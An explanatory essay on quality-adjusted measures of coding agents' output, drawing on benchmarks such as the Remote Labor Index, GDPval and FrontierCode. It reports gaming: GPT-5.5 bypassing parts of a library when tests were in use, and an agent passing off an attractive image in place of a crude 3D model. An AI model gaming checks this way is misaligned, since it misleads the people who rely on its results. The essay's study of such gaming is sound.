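Training can also teach an agent to test its work more thoroughly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that trained without seeing the tests that determined its reward, so its best way to earn that reward was to test its solutions against the full requirement. On one task, before training, it had tested its solution only on the kind of input the solution already handled. After training, it started with an example from the specification and looked for cases that would prove its interpretation wrong.

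Instructions are a weaker safeguard. In some runs, Ma and colleagues told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the library in use in all three of these runs, but GPT-5.5 bypassed parts of it in both runs where it used the tests.

An agent's users do have careers, and with an agent it costs them almost nothing to split one change into many small pull requests.

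The objection that people will game a count is therefore at least as strong for agents, especially since training affects every customer at once. But a company can keep the scoring tests secret and rerun the agents on new tests, which would be difficult with staff.

### Attention as the scarce input

Working hours limit how much code, including bad code, a programmer can hand to colleagues, but they don't limit agents. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. Another complained that checking the code had become the job of the person who receives it rather than the person who submits it.

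In the JetBrains survey, 55% of 299 respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and Agarwal and colleagues put the average time lost at 1.6 hours a week. Among technical staff who used coding agents themselves, 31% said the agents increased their mental load and 51% said they reduced it.

Maintainers of public projects have a similar problem. The Linux kernel documentation says they waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes. It tells AI assistants to try to demonstrate any nontrivial bug before reporting it.

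This difference strengthens the case against counting more than the other three do. Changes that nobody has time to check still raise the count, as in the example of the web shop's single reviewer. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore argues that the relevant question is whether the full workflow gets faster, not whether AI generates code faster.

### Fairness and morale

Counting lines is unfair to a programmer who spends a month on one difficult bug while a colleague makes fifty easy changes, and the programmer may resent it or leave. An agent has no salary or reputation at stake, so a buyer can give it deliberately difficult tasks, publish its failures and replace it the next day. Unfairness to the worker is one of the main objections to scoring by counts, and it doesn't apply to agents, at least on benchmarks.

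At work, however, a count of an agent's output usually also reflects how an engineer used it. If a dashboard shows more merged code from one agent, the main reason may be that its user delegates more. Lyu and colleagues interviewed an engineer who described how people can look faster individually while their AI-generated code slows down the whole team. The teammates who check that code would then look less productive.

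At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled material they suspected was AI-generated, compared with 50% of other respondents, and the leads reported no greater benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked with pseudonymous records, published only aggregate results and stated that the data are not used to evaluate individual employees. A company that wants to compare agents without ranking the people who use them could take the same precautions.

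## How to build a quality-adjusted measure

A quality-adjusted measure counts an agent's work, but excludes, weights or reduces each unit based on its quality. Whoever builds the measure therefore has to define good work before counting starts, as Drucker recommended. The main ways to build one are a gate, a weight, a deduction and a ratio, and they can rank the same two agents differently.

### Two invented agents

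In this invented example, the web shop gives two coding agents the same 100 tasks. Agent A passes the automatic tests on 80 of them with patches that total 12,000 lines. Agent B passes on 60 with 4,000 lines. A reviewer who doesn't know which agent wrote each patch then spends half an hour on each passing one, and finds 50 of A's and 45 of B's acceptable.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 12,000 | 4,000 |
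| Tasks passed | 80 | 60 |
| Tasks accepted | 50 | 45 |
| Passed but unacceptable | 30 | 15 |
| Hours of review | 40 | 30 |
| Accepted tasks per hour of review | 1.25 | 1.5 |

A's lead over B shrinks from 200% on lines of code to 33% on patches that pass the tests and 11% on accepted tasks. B leads on accepted tasks per hour of review and produces half as many patches that pass the tests but are still unacceptable, which matters whenever bad work causes harm.

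### A gate

A gate counts only the work that a reviewer accepts:

gated output = number of tasks with an acceptable result

The company needs a written standard and a reviewer who has no stake in the outcome and doesn't know who wrote the code. It should also mix in some patches written by people, because reviewers reject some of those too (METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them).

A lenient reviewer favors the agent that produces more bad work. If the reviewer accepts every good patch and a third of the bad ones, A's score rises from 50 to 60 and B's from 45 to 50, so A's lead doubles. If the reviewer accepts everything, the scores are 80 and 60, which is just the number of passes.

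A gate can also be too strict to distinguish between agents. None of the six models in Hong's report met Epoch AI's standard for employees, so a buyer who knew only that result couldn't choose among them.

### A weight

A weight gives some tasks or results more credit than others:

weighted output = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × grade of the result)

The grade might run from 0 to 1, and the weight might be a price or the hours a person would need to do the task. Suppose all of A's 50 accepted tasks are repairs worth $100 each, while B's 45 are 40 such repairs and five features worth $1,000 each. A then scores $5,000 and B scores $9,000.

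More than half of B's score comes from five tasks, so one mistaken price or verdict could change it considerably. Whoever sets the prices should do so before the agents start, because afterward they may be tempted to raise the price of whatever their favored agent did well. Even an honest price may reflect effort more than value, as a weight based on human time may.

### A deduction

A gate treats a rejected patch as if the agent had never written it. A deduction charges for it. If a good change is worth v and a bad one costs c, then:

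net value = acceptable changes × v − unacceptable changes × c

A's net value is 50v − 30c and B's is 45v − 15c. B leads when 15c is more than 5v, or when c is more than a third of v. If a good change is worth $300, the agents tie when a bad one costs $100:

| Cost of a bad change | Net value, agent A | Net value, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $13,500 | $12,750 |
| $100 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $400 | $3,000 | $7,500 |

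The harm a problem does depends largely on who notices it. A reviewer who sends a patch back may lose only an hour, but a fault in the payment system that review misses could cost the shop thousands of dollars. The shop could sensibly choose A for internal reports that an engineer always checks, and B for changes that go live without much review.

A company that doesn't put a number on bad work still makes an assumption about its cost. Counting accepted tasks sets c to zero. Counting passes gives a bad change the same credit as a good one, which amounts to setting c to −v. To adjust for quality, a company therefore has to state what bad work costs, though a rough estimate is often enough. Here the shop only has to decide whether a bad change costs more than a third of what a good one is worth.

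In real projects, the company also has to trace each defect to the change that caused it and record the hours of rework, which can take months. The formula leaves out defects that nobody finds, so a team can improve its score by looking for them less thoroughly.

### A ratio

A ratio divides accepted work by the human attention it required:

accepted work per hour = accepted tasks ÷ hours people spent instructing the agent, reviewing its work and correcting it

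The example counts only review time. It also assumes that every patch takes half an hour to read, which favors A because its patches average 150 lines and B's average 67. At 200 lines an hour, A's patches would take 60 hours to review and B's would take 20, so A would have 0.83 accepted tasks per hour of review and B would have 2.25.

The ratio doesn't measure how much work gets done. An agent that fixed one spelling mistake and needed half an hour of review would score 2.0, higher than both agents in the original comparison. At half an hour per patch, choosing A over B gives the shop five more accepted tasks for ten more hours of review, which is worthwhile if the reviewer has nothing more useful to do.

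A worse problem is that careless review improves the ratio. If the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each patch instead of 30, both scores double. The company would need someone else to recheck a sample of the accepted work, and it would also have to log people's hours by task.

### Paid projects and a reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a gate to freelance work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated videos, floor plans, data analysis and games. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

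Three judges compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Detailed checklists were often inadequate in early trials, because work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

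In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate of the six agents tested, at 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

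Agents have clearly become much better at this work, but the improvement may not come entirely from the models. For the 15.8% result, the evaluators used stronger scaffolds and added a second agent that criticized each deliverable until the first had improved it. They also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. However, nearly all the work was failing, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Random judges who each accepted 41% would agree only about 52% of the time, so a high agreement rate on today's best agents would be much stronger evidence that the judging is reliable. The researchers expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

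A weighted version of the index adds up what the professionals charged for the projects an agent completed. In the original test, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5 earned $1,180 and Grok 4 earned $858. The two agents were about one project apart, so neither ranking means much. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the available $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues also cite SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark of freelance software engineering tasks priced at about $1 million in total.

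Another of the index's measures, "autoflation", estimates how much a client could save by using agents wherever their work is acceptable and cheaper:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project ÷ sum of the professionals' prices)

If every agent fails a project, the formula uses the professional's price. It leaves out the cost of the failed attempts and of the client's time spent discovering the failures, so in effect it also sets c to zero.

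The index has a large gap for someone buying a coding agent. It excludes back-end development, the part of a service users don't see, because judges can't easily evaluate it on the index's web platform. The shop's order export and payment system would both be excluded. The index also leaves out projects that involve teamwork or conversation with the client.

### Experts' preferences and the cost of checking

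*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures quality by comparing models' work with that of professionals. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, including software development, to supply tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled results from models and people. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

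The experts often disagreed. The researchers scored each comparison as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, which averaged 71%. Experts who chose a winner by tossing a coin would average 50%, so a single verdict is weak evidence. The benchmark therefore averages nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks.

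Work can also lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts reexamined the GPT-5 results that had lost, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's work. A buyer who needs a working report may therefore find a lower standard more appropriate than beating an expert with 14 years' experience, the average in this study.

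The study also shows how much of a speed gain can disappear once people check the work. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without the model. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time, M + R + (1 − w)H, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but reviewing its output and redoing the task when that output fell short made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

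The model saves time only if w exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. Almost all of this threshold comes from the review, so faster models would barely change it. An agent whose work was easier to check could save people more time than one that finished sooner.

The formula is too harsh because it assumes that the expert always starts from scratch, when many losing results would need only small corrections. But it also assumes that the expert recognizes every bad result, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classified roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic. If each of those cost 100 times as much as an ordinary failure, they would account for about three quarters of the total cost of failure. A trial with only 15 bad patches, like agent B's, might easily contain no catastrophes, so c is very hard to estimate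 from a small trial.

### Grading code by a maintainer's standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, combines a gate with a weight. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines good code as code that a project's maintainer would merge. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The original version had 150 tasks.

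Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before a merge. Others, such as readability, affect only the score:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, weight of the criteria it meets ÷ weight of all criteria

Besides checking whether the new code works, the benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the old code. They should fail there, because a test that passes before the repair doesn't detect the fault. The benchmark can also limit how many lines and files a patch changes, so a padded solution may lose credit. A language model grades qualities such as readability, and another tool uses a model to adapt the tests to different valid solutions.

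In one task, the agent has to create a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was the same, so an ordinary test would have missed this. The maintainer had made proper use of the function a blocker because if someone later changed where warnings go, the first line and the remaining lines would end up in different places.

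Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a revised version also gave zero to runs that looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Anthropic's table lists version 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they don't report how often two maintainers would agree. This omission matters more for a buyer who wants a general ranking of coding agents than for one who wants to satisfy a particular maintainer.

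Quality-adjusted scores can disagree about how far apart two models are. Opus 5.5 is only 3.6 points behind Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is about half of Fable 5.2's. Even on the same tasks, the ranking can depend on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work in the same table, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% under a grading rubric, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on Elo, a rating usually calculated from head-to-head comparisons.

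### DORA and SPACE

Companies can't run a blind trial for every change, so frameworks for measuring teams rely mostly on records and surveys. DORA's best-known measures include deployment frequency, failure rate, the time a change takes to reach users, and the time a team takes to recover from a failure. By these measures, a change is good if it doesn't cause a failure in use.

Third Bit's *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on mistakes in productivity studies, recommends tracking deployment frequency together with the failure rate for at least three to six months, and comparing the results with those of a team that doesn't use the tool. That way, a team doesn't look good just because it deploys more often. But managers still have to decide how much extra speed would justify an extra failure.

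Suppose the web shop made 20 deployments a month before it adopted an agent, and one failed. It now makes 40, and four fail. Each month it has 17 more successful deployments and three more failures. If the deployments are otherwise alike, the shop is better off unless the harm from a failure is more than 5.7 times the benefit of a successful deployment. The agent may therefore be well worth using even though the failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%.

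There is no agreement rate to report because no panel of judges is involved, but two teams may still disagree on what counts as a failure. The export missing its last row would count at a company that logs every customer complaint, but perhaps not at one that logs only outages.

SPACE, a broader framework that Forsgren and colleagues proposed in 2021, stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Quality belongs mainly under performance, while counts of commits and pull requests belong under activity. The framework has no formula for combining the five areas and no fixed definition of quality. Forsgren and colleagues encourage managers to look at several areas together, so that they notice exhausted reviewers even when more code is being merged.

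Satisfaction here means the engineers' satisfaction, which is measured largely through surveys. *How to Be Wrong* warns that new tools feel faster because they are new, and that employees may say what management wants to hear. Surveys are still useful because they can show whether checking an agent's work has become a burden, which deployment records don't show.

Mandl and Mandl suggest a similar mix of lead time, defect density, maintainability, security and developer satisfaction. Defect density is usually measured per line of code, though, so padding the code lowers it.

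### Noise and delay

Judging quality takes a lot of work. For the Remote Labor Index, three judges each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on a result, which comes to about 137 hours for all 240 projects. GDPval's comparisons take more than an hour each, so nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks require about 2,000 hours per model. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of the 20 practitioners said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was actually good. One of them said that "taste", the sense of where and how to change a program, distinguishes excellent developers but that nobody knows how to measure it.

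The results are also noisy. In the invented comparison, A's lead of five accepted tasks could easily be luck, because the difference has a standard error of about seven tasks if the two agents' results are independent. That figure doesn't account for inconsistent reviewers.

These are good reasons to report a margin of error, but not to go back to counting lines, because even an exact line count doesn't measure how many changes were acceptable. A company can limit review time by judging only a random sample of changes. If it merges 300 changes and a blind reviewer finds 30 of 50 sampled changes acceptable, the estimate is 180 acceptable changes, with a plausible range from about 140 to 220. At half an hour per change, the review takes 25 hours. The estimate is too rough to detect a 5% improvement, but it would show whether most of the merged work was poor.

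Delay is harder to avoid because some defects take months to appear. The shop could use reviewers' verdicts for this month's decisions, then correct the verdicts once it knows which changes caused defects.

### AI judges

AI judges are faster and cheaper, but they can be wrong in ways that favor particular models. The Center for AI Safety tested one on the Remote Labor Index, after adjusting it so that its overall acceptance rate on older models matched the human judges'. On two newer models, it was far too generous:

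| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge must have accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 work that the human judges rejected. The Center for AI Safety explains that proper evaluation requires opening the files in professional software, which agents still do poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but a judge that looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was crude.

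The AI judge ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could help a buyer choose between them, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how much work the agents could do without supervision.

GDPval's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Its agreement with experts was lower when it graded the more capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to evidence that models tend to favor their own output. Human judges may also have preferences about style, and hiding the models' names doesn't fully solve the problem because the output can still hint at which model wrote it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

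A sensible compromise is to use tests and other automatic checks where possible, and an AI judge only for the rest. People should recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts for every new model because, as the Remote Labor Index shows, an old calibration isn't enough.

### Adjusted scores as targets

Goodhart's law also applies to adjusted scores. Engineers can pass a review gate more often by choosing a lenient reviewer, and they can improve a ratio by skimming the code. Weighting by estimated hours gives them a reason to exaggerate the estimates, and deducting points for bugs gives them a reason not to report them.

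But working toward a score isn't always harmful. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote instructions that made GPT-5 check the layout of its documents before submitting them. Its win rate rose by five points, and the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared. These changes would also have helped the people using the documents. Working toward a score is harmful when an agent raises the score without improving the work, as with the picture of the bathroom.

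FrontierCode's task writers try to find such shortcuts in advance. For each task, the writer tries to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The writer also creates an unusual but valid solution to check that the criteria don't reject it. Cognition also keeps the tasks private. A company can also have people outside the team audit accepted work, using a method that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

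### Code that only agents maintain

Many standards for good code exist because people have to read it. If agents do all the maintenance, a measure that penalizes awkward names or long functions could reject code that works. P8, the interviewee who imagines regenerating code instead of preserving it, compares this to the arrival of compilers. Programmers at first wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped looking at it.

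The comparison between agents and compilers is limited because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, while an agent often has to guess what a vague request means. Messy code can also make an agent's work harder. Other practitioners told Lyu and colleagues that they gave agents short material to avoid confusing them, and that agents left obsolete copies of code, so readers had to understand both versions. An agent may well have the same difficulty, and it uses tokens every time it reads the extra code.

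In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 67.1% of respondents considered it effective to keep the specifications and tests needed to regenerate software, compared with 53.9% for handing maintenance back to AI when people no longer understood the code.

A company can also test maintainability directly. Borg and colleagues had new developers extend code that others had written, and a company could run the same experiment with new agents. If the agents extend untidy code as reliably as tidy code and at no greater cost, style should count for less in the score. Requirements such as correct totals and secure payments would stay the same whether people or agents maintain the code.

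### When a plain count is good enough

If two agents have the same share of acceptable work, a count of passes ranks them correctly on both accepted tasks and net value, provided the average pass does more good than harm. If 60% of passes are acceptable, this condition holds when the harm from a bad change is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. Above that ratio, the agent with more passes has the lower net value.

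The acceptance rates don't have to match exactly. A has a third more passes than B, so B would need an acceptance rate a third higher to match A on accepted tasks, but its rate is only a fifth higher (75% against 62.5%). A buyer who cares only about accepted tasks, and not about review time or the cost of bad patches, could have chosen A from the number of passes alone.

A plain count also works well when the units are similar, a reliable check covers nearly everything that matters, and mistakes are easy to undo. Replacing an outdated command in 400 places meets these conditions. Converting old test files to a new format might also meet them, if the converted tests still catch the same faults.

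Code volume is still useful as a warning. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 65.8% of respondents considered it effective to treat volume this way, as P8 does, and not as a target. If an agent's monthly output suddenly triples, the shop should check whether its reviewer can keep up, even without a quality-adjusted score.
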